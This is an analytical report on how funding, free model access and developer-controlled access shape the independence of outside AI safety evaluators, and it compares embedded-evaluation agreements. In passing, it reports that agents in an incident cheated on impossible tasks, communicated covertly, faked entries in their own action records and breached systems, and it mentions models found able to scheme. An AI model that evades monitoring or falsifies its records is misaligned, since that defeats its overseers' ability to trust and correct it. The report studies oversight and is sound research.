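Epoch also has developers as clients, and it names Google among the companies that fund it. Before accepting a project, it considers, among other things, whether it will have full control over what it publishes and whether the work will be public. Confidential work for governments is one exception. These are good criteria, but Epoch applies them itself, and a client that disliked the results could still go elsewhere next time.

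In September 2026, Anthropic said it would directly fund its first embedded evaluators, from Accenture's AI business, Faculty, because the work was important and urgent. It acknowledged that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and said it would prefer pooled or government money in the long run. METR and other nonprofits were discussing similar work at Anthropic, which they would fund themselves.

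There is still a reasonable case for making developers pay. They create the risks and earn money from the models, while donors have no obligation to keep funding safety tests of commercial products. Good tests can also cost more than a small nonprofit can afford. One evaluator told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that a responsible test of hacking ability would require buying information about "zero-days", which are software flaws still unknown to the software's maker. One can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for them. Ten could cost $1 million, about an eighth of METR's total spending in 2024.

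A developer dismissed this evaluator's concern and suggested that its model look for new flaws on the open internet instead. That would be cheaper, but it would mean testing the model on other people's real systems. An evaluator without its own money may have to choose between a test like that and no test.

### Free use of models

Developers charge for their models by the token, a short piece of text such as a word or part of one. METR says developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided it with "significant free tokens". An agent working on a long software task can use a very large number of tokens, so free use saves METR a substantial amount of money.

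METR uses free tokens from AI developers for its general research and engineering as well as for evaluations. According to its 2025 fundraising post, several developers gave it free access even when it was not testing anything for them. If a developer ended this free access, METR's everyday work would become more expensive.

METR states that it does not accept compensation for its risk assessments, but OpenAI counts free or subsidized use of its models as compensation. Both statements can be honest, because METR refuses cash and discloses the model access it receives, but "unpaid" is too strong a word for the arrangement.

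The value of METR's free tokens is not public. Epoch's $600,000 computing grant in July 2026 gives a rough idea of what a research organization might need, although the two do different work. With $71 million in commitments, METR could probably afford to pay for its routine use of public models, which would be a cheap way to remove one conflict of interest. Paying would not help with unreleased models, which aren't for sale.

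### Investors, owners and other business

Venture capital puts a different pressure on Vals AI, because its investors want it to grow. As long as it mainly serves businesses choosing a model, those investors should want accurate scores, since customers would eventually stop paying for misleading comparisons. The incentive to score accurately would weaken if developers became its most valuable customers, because a developer wants its own model to do well.

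An evaluator's investors can also have interests in the companies it examines. Anthropic joined a $50 million funding round for Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire has since agreed to study OpenAI's models during training. If Anthropic still holds its shares, it partly owns a company that works with its main rival's unfinished models. A minority stake doesn't give Anthropic access to what Goodfire learns, but OpenAI has reason to be careful about what it shares.

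A damaging report from Faculty could harm the joint business that Accenture runs with Anthropic, and that business may well be worth more to Accenture than the evaluation. In that case, making Faculty's fee independent of its findings would leave most of the conflict of interest in place. Managing Faculty separately would help somewhat, but Accenture's owners would still profit from both businesses.

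Epoch, a nonprofit, holds semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. It reasons that these stocks would give it more money if AI grows quickly, which is when its work would matter most. An organization that measures AI progress can therefore gain financially when the market believes that progress is fast. Any one Epoch report probably has a tiny effect on the portfolio, but holding no AI stocks would avoid the question of a conflict of interest. Epoch has also done research for investors, including Bridgewater's AIA Labs and Sequoia Capital Global Equities.

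### Funders that several evaluators share

Some donors support more than one evaluator. Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have each supported both METR and Epoch, and the Audacious Project supports METR and RAND. If one of these donors lost interest in AI, at least two evaluators would lose money at once.

A few of the donors have also invested in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and personally gave Epoch $600,000 in January 2025. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, also invested in the 2021 round. Their stakes may have changed since then.

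Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved shares in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, according to Protos's summary of Forbes reporting. Forbes valued the shares at $500 million that November and later estimated that they amounted to at most 0.8% of Anthropic. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, a 0.8% stake would be worth about $7.7 billion.

In September 2026, the writer Kevin Bass used this stake to argue that METR was not independent of Anthropic. He said that Moskovitz's shares help fund Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, the foundation Moskovitz and Tuna created, and that both support METR, which then writes favorable reviews of Anthropic. Bass also claimed that Moskovitz's money pays for journalism about the dangers of AI, and that this keeps attention on Anthropic. He called for a congressional investigation. His post had nearly 5 million views when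 Protos reported on it, without checking his claims.

The argument is partly right. Moskovitz does have a stake in Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has criticized METR for its links to people and investors connected with Anthropic.

Moskovitz's link to METR is much less certain. METR doesn't name Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures among its funders. But its list includes pooled funds whose donors it doesn't name and ends with "many others", so some of Moskovitz's money could have reached METR. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, replied that the Anthropic shares had not gone to his organization. Moskovitz said the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit.

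Moskovitz's reply answers the charge that he is enriching himself, but a foundation with valuable Anthropic shares has more to give away when Anthropic does well, so its grantees could benefit too. This could bias an evaluator only if it believed that its report could noticeably change Anthropic's value and that a useful part of the gain would come back as grants. That seems a weak motive compared with the wish to keep a developer's cooperation.

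Bass aimed his argument at METR, but it fits Epoch better because Coefficient Giving has openly provided nearly all of Epoch's listed donations. Even in Epoch's case, the known facts show a possible conflict of interest but no influence on any result. Coefficient Giving requires staff who recommend grants to disclose close relationships that could create a conflict.

Avoiding every donor with a stake in AI would be very hard, because it would rule out much of American philanthropy. Members of the Audacious Project include MacKenzie Scott, whose fortune comes from Amazon shares, and the Gates Foundation, whose wealth came largely from Microsoft. Amazon develops its own models, and METR has run a pilot risk assessment with it. It would make more sense to ask how much of an evaluator's budget comes from one donor, and how much that donor would lose if a particular developer did badly. Readers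 can't work out either from METR's public list.

### Is unpaid work independent work?

METR doesn't accept fees, so it doesn't have to worry about losing a paying client over a critical report. For example, it took no money from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack, so nobody could dismiss its findings as the work of a contractor. Independent funding also means METR can choose its own research, which it says lets it follow the most promising lines.

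METR doesn't appear to protect developers in its published work. It publicized GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. In March 2026, it attacked Anthropic's monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities, which counts against Bass's claim that METR is lenient with Anthropic in particular.

But evaluators that take developers' money have published unwelcome findings too. Apollo had commercial contracts with developers in 2024. That December, it reported that several leading models, including OpenAI's new o1, could scheme, or secretly pursue goals that their users or developers don't share. The press covered the findings widely, and OpenAI kept inviting Apollo back. Epoch has taken money from both OpenAI and Google, and it publishes results that let readers compare the two companies' models directly.

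These examples show that a paid evaluator can criticize a client, but not how often one softens a conclusion or avoids an awkward question, because such decisions leave no public trace. Comparing the reports of paid and unpaid evaluators doesn't help much either, since METR, Apollo and SecureBio test for different things. If METR's talks with Anthropic succeed, a paid evaluator and a self-funded one could examine the same company's safeguards. Differences between their reports would be better evidence of payment's influence than anything available now, although the two evaluators might also differ in skill and in what Anthropic let them see.

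For now, refusing fees seems to remove one of several sources of pressure. METR could replace a lost donor and pay for the tokens it now gets for free, but only a model's developer can give it access before release, however much money donors provide.

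## How does dependence on developers for access affect evaluators?

Developers set the terms for testing an unreleased model and decide whether to invite an evaluator again. An evaluator that publishes an unwelcome finding therefore risks losing future access, even when the developer doesn't pay it. This reliance on the company under evaluation can be called access dependence.

Developers also largely control what outsiders assess and what becomes public, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that independent evaluation currently relies on the "goodwill" of a few companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". METR has disclosed that its work with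 non-public models and its free use of developers' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

If a developer stops inviting an evaluator, the evaluator can still test the model after release, as any customer can. One of the sample contracts OpenAI published lets researchers publish noncommercial results from a public model without the company's approval. But testing after release is too late to influence the release, and the evaluator probably can't get a version with fewer safeguards.

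### When does candor pay?

Suppose an evaluator has found something that the developer would rather not see in print, and it can either report the finding candidly or soften it. Let *b* be what the evaluator gains from candor, including its reputation and the good it does by warning people. Let *V* be the value of its future access to the developer's models, and *p* be how much candor raises the probability of losing that access. The expected loss from candor is *pV*, so the evaluator is better off being candid when *b* is greater than *pV*.

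In an example with invented numbers, candor is worth 3 points to the evaluator and future access is worth 20. If candor adds a 10% risk of losing access, the expected loss is 2 points, so the evaluator does better by being candid. If the added risk is 20%, the expected loss is 4 points, so the evaluator does better by softening the report. The two choices are equally good at an added risk of 15%, which is 3 divided by 20.

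Dependence on a developer for access can affect an evaluator even if the developer never makes a threat, because the evaluator acts on its own estimate of *p*, which may be too high.

The gain from candor also depends on the finding. If a model could help someone build a weapon, a clear warning is very valuable, and an evaluator that hid the danger could lose its reputation if the truth came out. An evaluator loses much less by choosing a milder word or moving a criticism to a footnote. By this reasoning, dependence on developers is much more likely to put pressure on an evaluator's tone and emphasis than to make it conceal a serious danger.

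Evaluators that care about safety still face the pressure. An evaluator that wants to prevent a catastrophe has a strong reason to warn the public now, but also a strong reason to keep its access to the company for when a more dangerous model arrives.

### How concentration changes the calculation

An evaluator with one client has more to lose from being dropped than an evaluator with several. But a developer with few credible evaluators to choose from will find it harder to drop one. The table continues the invented example, with candor still worth 3 points.

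| Evaluator's situation | Value of access at risk (*V*) | Added risk of losing it (*p*) | Expected loss (*pV*) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One client, easy to replace | 20 | 20% | 4 | Soften |
| Four equal clients, easy to replace | 5 | 20% | 1 | Be candid |
| One client, hard to replace | 20 | 5% | 1 | Be candid |

Having several clients helps an evaluator only if the clients act independently. If all four developers would avoid an evaluator that had embarrassed one of them, the evaluator would again risk all 20 points.

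Apollo is closer than METR to having a single client, since most of its system card work has been for OpenAI. Both organizations are hard to replace, though, because few others have years of experience with unreleased models. A developer that dropped either one after a critical report would also have to explain why that evaluator's work was missing from its next system card.

This protection has limits. NPR reported in the fall of 2026 that no law required developers to use outside evaluators, so a developer could drop one without finding a replacement. It could also keep the evaluator but give it less time or an older version of the model, which would attract less attention than dropping it.

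Adding new evaluators might make the problem worse. As long as developers choose who tests their models, a developer with ten qualified evaluators available can easily replace a critic, so each evaluator could become more cautious. Adan and colleagues recommend written access terms that last several years and cover renewal. A developer bound by such terms couldn't easily punish an evaluator by leaving it out of the next test.

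### Limited access and short deadlines

In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe the access evaluators get in practice. They classified types of access using public reports by developers and evaluators, existing standards, the research literature and consultations with experts. They did not count how often evaluators receive each type, so their examples can't show what is typical.

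Developers often give evaluators only "black-box" access, which lets them query the model and sometimes read its chain of thought. "Grey-box" access also gives evaluators a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, or lets them train the model further on their own data. "White-box" access gives them a full view of the internals. Evaluators with only black-box access are more likely to miss a dangerous ability.

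Deadlines are often short too. Outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones. If evaluators had more time, though, the developer might change the model so much before release that the results no longer applied.

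Evaluators have proposed a similar minimum themselves. AEF-1 (2025) is a set of minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, under which an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Conrad Stosz of Transluce and colleagues wrote it for the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group that Stosz chairs. Kalkar and colleagues cite AEF-1 to support their claim that developers demand very short turnarounds. But AEF-1 is a standard rather than an empirical study, so it is better evidence of what evaluators think they need than of what developers usually give them.

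SecureBio had far fewer than 20 days to test OpenAI's Astra model before its release. NPR reported that the two organizations had agreed on five business days, but that SecureBio received only four, after it had already reduced the scope of its assessment. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. SecureBio seems to have had more time, up to 18 days, with GPT-6.2 Astra that fall.

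A company in a hurry to release a product would set short deadlines even for evaluators it liked, so these deadlines don't show that developers are punishing critics. But SecureBio cut its plans instead of refusing the work, which suggests that evaluators have little control over the terms. A short deadline can also protect a developer from bad news, without any pressure on the evaluator, by leaving too little time to find dangers.

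### Why developers limit access

Developers explain their caution in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members build advanced AI. The report describes those members' practices and is not an independent study.

One reason is security. Evaluators may need a model with fewer safeguards, or documents describing how the safeguards work, and an attacker could use either. The Forum therefore expects evaluators to prove that they can protect sensitive information before they receive it.

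Another reason is trade secrets. The Forum recommends giving evaluators only the information they need and protecting training data and model weights. It adds that repeating a developer's tests takes a lot of time and computing power, and that the developer may be unable to share some of its methods securely.

Charnock and colleagues also warn that an evaluator could accidentally leak a developer's information to rivals. Even grey-box access can reveal details of a model's size and design. They think developers can probably manage these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, giving evaluators temporary accounts, or having them read documents on site.

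Working for several developers makes an evaluator less dependent on any one of them, but it also gives each developer a reason to share less, because developers have a legitimate concern that information will reach their rivals.

Outsiders also struggle to tell whether a security limit is necessary or just convenient for the developer. The Forum lets developers decide when to bring in evaluators and how deeply to involve them. A company could cite trade secrets to avoid an embarrassing question, and the evaluator might not be able to prove that this was the motive. But the Forum acknowledges that few organizations can do rigorous and secure assessments, so developers have some reason to keep the good ones willing to work with them.

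### METR's investigation at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much a developer can control even when it cooperates. OpenAI agreed to the investigation on July 29, 2026, about two weeks after the attack. OpenAI first planned to have three researchers on site for two days, then invited them back twice in August for two days each time. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

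The agreement covered seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to hide their actions. Six were close to questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test had contributed to the agents' behavior. METR found that it had, because some of the hacking tasks were impossible, which led agents to look for ways to cheat.

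METR's agreement also excluded the important questions of how training had produced the behavior, whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were good enough. It did not cover the agents' use of message boards during training since May or their later breach of OpenAI's own systems.

Even within those limits, OpenAI gave the researchers more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. The researchers also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. To check whether the records were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board.

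The evaluators could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. They also could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to request the data they wanted. They received far more than they could read in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, although other copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. METR caught several errors in Sol's work and expected there were more. According to The Decoder, METR thought a full investigation, including of the causes in training, could take weeks or months.

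OpenAI agreed in advance that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from METR's public report. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public report, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the internal model. METR stated at the top of the public report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the text noted otherwise.

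*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues for a much narrower redaction right, limited to sensitive information, that would leave the evaluator in control of the text. OpenAI's right was as broad as the one it had over the Sol report, although nothing in METR's account suggests OpenAI used it to block a finding.

The published findings were bad for OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that the company had meant to keep separate from each other found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some also learned to fake entries in the records of their own actions.

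METR kept its access during the investigation despite its criticism. After METR noted in its second draft that the data was incomplete, OpenAI arranged the third visit and supplied a much larger set of records. OpenAI also chose METR as one of the four organizations to get deeper access in November. In this case, *p* was probably low. But the attack had drawn worldwide attention and OpenAI had promised to work with outsiders, so dropping METR would have looked very bad. A critical finding about an obscure model might carry more risk.

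### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Evaluators also depend on the developer's employees to find and explain data. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's response to the attack.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

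Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. He called the firings "pretextual". Wang, whose account has less to do with evaluators, said that OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to that inbox for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove that access.

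On October 8, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. They urged the company to keep working with outside researchers and warned that the firings had frightened their former colleagues. Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dispute as an excuse to pull back from METR.

OpenAI rejected this account, saying that all three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they described in their letter. In the same statement, which appears in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns. The company told NPR that each of the three had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside group, according to KJZZ's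 *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It also said that it agreed with the letter's recommendations and was completing contracts with outside evaluators.

The public evidence isn't enough to determine who is right. OpenAI has not described the breach in detail, and the former employees may not know or may not have disclosed everything the company found. People familiar with the matter said the allegation was about sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. METR declined to comment on the firings.

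OpenAI and METR reached an agreement in November, so the feared break between them did not happen. The agreement doesn't show whether the firings were fair, because a company could punish employees for talking to an evaluator and still want the evaluator's public approval.

Even if OpenAI was right to fire them, the dismissals could still make evaluation harder. CNBC reported that Balesni told his followers that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Employees risk their jobs, rather than future access, so if they can't tell which conversations OpenAI allows, the safest choice is to say little. An evaluator could then keep its access and still learn less. Clear written rules about what staff may share would protect both them and the company's secrets.

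### Has an evaluator softened a finding to keep access?

There appears to be no documented case of an evaluator changing or hiding a substantive finding to keep its access. The closest evidence is a footnote in METR's Hugging Face report. METR wrote that it was aware during the investigation that it might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this concern "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process". METR still stood by its substantive claims and conclusions.

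METR's footnote is direct evidence that concern about future access influenced how an evaluator presented its work. METR also edited the report, including its emphasis and tone, in response to OpenAI's comments. But METR doesn't say which judgment calls the concern affected, so readers can't tell whether it made any passage milder. The changes may have been small, and an evaluator that put access above everything else would be unlikely to have published the footnote.

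METR worried not only about losing its own invitations but also that developers might stop letting any outside researchers investigate serious incidents. That concern is public-spirited, but like self-interest, it gives METR a reason to write a report that the developer finds acceptable.

The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that evaluators rarely soften their reports. OpenAI's sample contracts require written approval before an evaluator publishes results from an unreleased model, and they keep their terms confidential. An evaluator that lost access after refusing to tone down a report might therefore be unable to explain why. One sample contract lifts confidentiality after two years for anything that isn't a trade secret, so some disputes could still come to light. For the Hugging Face investigation, a reviewer with no stake in METR's access could compare the private and public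 versions of the report.

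## What may evaluators see and publish when they work inside a developer?

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A model could also cause serious trouble inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with its successor's training. Apollo therefore wanted evaluators to work inside developers with the same access as employees.

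Anthropic and OpenAI promised something close to this in September 2026. Their later agreements differ widely in what evaluators can see and how much of it the public will be able to read.

### The promises of September 2026

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explained the commitment. Embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could observe models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and talk directly to staff. They could also report incidents.

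Altman replied on the day of Amodei's essay and, by Mowshowitz's account, pledged that OpenAI would do the same as Anthropic. His phrase was "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

The White House accord of September 29 is voluntary and seems to commit companies to less. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the relevant clause as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI, quoted by ITPro, said it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Neither description mentions employee-like access, so a company could probably keep this promise by hiring an outside team for a conventional test.

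"Employee-like access" describes what evaluators can see, but not what they may publish. Anthropic acknowledged in September that no standards existed for either. An evaluator who had full access but could not publish any findings might still help the developer fix faults, but the public would have to rely on the developer's account of the result.

### Negotiations over publication

In mid-October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared the findings would leak trade secrets. According to a later Reuters story, carried by CNA as *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, this was hard to settle because information that a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to how risky its models are. For example, a report on whether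 a new training method makes models deceptive has to disclose something about the method.

METR published its own proposal on October 14, asking for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day, and a person familiar with the talks told Reuters that the company had recently become more open in negotiations. METR probably had some bargaining power by then, since Anthropic had publicly promised to embed evaluators and few other organizations could do the work.

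### Anthropic's three tiers

CNA reported that Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. In the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. In the second, they get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact passages, but the evaluators can publicly challenge the redactions. The third tier has similar publication rights to the second and adds employee-like access.

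METR is in the third tier. Six of its employees have office space and computers at Anthropic and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture (the design of their neural networks). Clubic reported that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but generally tries to share it, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

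Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks Anthropic has cut too much, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted text. METR also promised to describe the scope, access and other limitations of its work in its report, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

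In return, the six accepted binding agreements and work apart from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. The separation protects Anthropic's secrets but also keeps METR's other experts from checking the team's conclusions against the evidence.

SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous report. Stricter control makes some sense here because details about biological weapons can be dangerous, but a requirement for approval also covers the review's conclusions. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the review, which gives SecureBio a reason to stay on good terms with the company while the review is under way.

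In September, Anthropic introduced its partnership with Faculty as a step toward embedded evaluation. Anthropic and Accenture, Faculty's owner, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity. But by mid-October, Anthropic described its partnerships with evaluators other than METR as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Only METR had the kind of access required by Anthropic's definition of an embedded evaluator.

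### OpenAI's agreements

OpenAI had tried a form of embedded evaluation before Altman's pledge. From July 21 to August 11, 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research had access to its internal code and documentation and to some technical staff. OpenAI received the full 61-page report. Reuters reported that METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary and had given OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information. They could not independently disclose the redactions, although they could in some earlier evaluations. They said they expected more transparency in future.

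On November 16, OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It said the evaluators would receive "some of the same internal resources" that its own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs.

Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the measures that keep them, or their successors, under control. It will test four claims: that training did not encourage such behavior, that demanding tests don't bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. For agreed models and periods, Apollo can query versions of a model saved at different points in training and read the available records of the model's reasoning and rewards.

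METR's first assessment concerns misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for successful actions. METR can set its own priorities within that run, test saved versions of the model, and read records of what the model did and what OpenAI's monitors flagged. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI and METR had only a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, which would cover the monitoring systems.

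Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will review some of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw chain of thought. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

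OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which is drawn from the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings.

Goodfire's terms are the vaguest. Mowshowitz thinks its work on OpenAI's training runs looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

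| Agreement | Staff | Duration | Access | Approval needed to publish? | Redaction rights | May evaluators disclose redactions? | Employee interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (third tier) | 6 | From October 2026 | Similar to Anthropic's risk teams, with three exclusions | No | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Yes, and METR may challenge them | Anthropic encourages staff to share information |
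| SecureBio at Anthropic (first tier) | | | Review of one risk report chapter | Yes | | | |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI (summer pilot) | 2 | 3 weeks | Internal code and documentation | | Sensitive information; public version limited to a broad summary | Not independently | Some technical staff |
| Apollo at OpenAI | 6 | 4 months | Agreed models, periods and claims | No | Confidential information, including evidence | Yes, with their effect on conclusions | Staff chosen by OpenAI; publication needs attestation or independent proof |
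| METR at OpenAI | | | One large training run | | Confidential information | | |
| Transluce at OpenAI | | 6 weeks | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts | No, but no results on unreleased internal models | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Yes, if they affect conclusions | Pre-approved researchers |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | | | Models during training | | Confidential information | | |

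An agreement may include a term even if its cell is blank. The redaction entries for METR and Goodfire at OpenAI are based on the company's general statement that evaluators can publish after it redacts confidential information.

### Apollo's right to explain what it couldn't see

OpenAI agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and presents it as essential to the pilot.

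If Apollo asks for the records of a training run, OpenAI may refuse because sharing them is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It agreed not to withhold data merely because the data might look bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo continues with the evidence it has and lists in its report the questions it couldn't assess.

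When Apollo is ready to publish, OpenAI can again limit what the public learns. It may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but as before, not simply because the finding is unfavorable. Apollo can then explain how the redaction affects its conclusion and how well readers can still judge it.

The clause helps because readers won't mistake missing evidence for good news. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood could not independently tell readers what OpenAI had removed, so readers had no good way to judge how complete the summary was. The clause also gives OpenAI a reason to redact less, since a long list of unanswered questions would embarrass the company.

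But Apollo can't use the clause to make OpenAI hand anything over. The clause lets OpenAI refuse in order to protect intellectual property but not to avoid embarrassment, and Apollo would struggle to prove that OpenAI had given the first reason to hide the second.

### Attestation of what employees say

Apollo's agreement has a separate rule for information from conversations with OpenAI's staff. It works as follows:

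1. OpenAI chooses which employees may speak with Apollo, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation.
2. An employee tells Apollo something relevant. Apollo can't publish it on the strength of the conversation alone.
3. Apollo can look for independent evidence, such as an entry in a log. If it establishes the fact that way, it doesn't need OpenAI to confirm it.
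4. Apollo can also ask OpenAI for an attestation, which is a formal statement from the company that the information is true. If OpenAI provides one, Apollo can publish.
5. If OpenAI declines and Apollo has no independent evidence, the information stays out of the report. Apollo can still say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

The rule is reasonable because employees can misremember events or talk about work they don't know well, and one careless remark could lead to a damaging headline. A formal statement is usually more reliable and would be hard for the company to disown later.

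Some important facts exist only in people's memories. If a manager ignored a spoken warning, the warning won't appear in any log, and OpenAI would have to confirm its own failure before the public could read about it. When Apollo requests an attestation, OpenAI also learns what Apollo has heard. With a short list of approved employees, the company could often guess who had spoken. The October firings, which OpenAI says were for other violations, had already made some staff nervous about talking to outsiders. The private interviews METR proposed would reduce this danger.

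### How one finding would reach the public

A hypothetical case shows how much the terms matter. Suppose evaluators study a model that a developer uses only internally. The logs show that the monitoring system missed 8% of the model's work for three weeks because a secret training method produced records the system couldn't read. An engineer also tells the evaluators that managers knew about the gap for ten days before fixing it, but nothing in writing confirms this.

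Assume that each evaluator has the job of examining this problem and that the developer uses every restriction available to it.

| Agreement | What the public could read |
|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Monitoring missed 8% of the model's work for three weeks, and managers were slow to act. Anthropic removed the cause. |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Nothing, if Anthropic refused to approve the report. |
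| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Monitoring had gaps. The summary would give no independent account of what OpenAI had removed. |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Monitoring had a gap, but OpenAI removed the evidence of its size and cause. OpenAI also declined to attest to something an employee said, which limits Apollo's judgment of how the company responded. |
| METR at OpenAI | Monitoring had a gap, without the confidential details. METR would probably add that details were missing, because it seeks the right to do so. |
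| Transluce at OpenAI | No result about this model. Transluce could say that OpenAI's restrictions had affected its conclusions, and the board committee would receive the full findings. |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Possibly nothing, since OpenAI's researchers are the main audience. |

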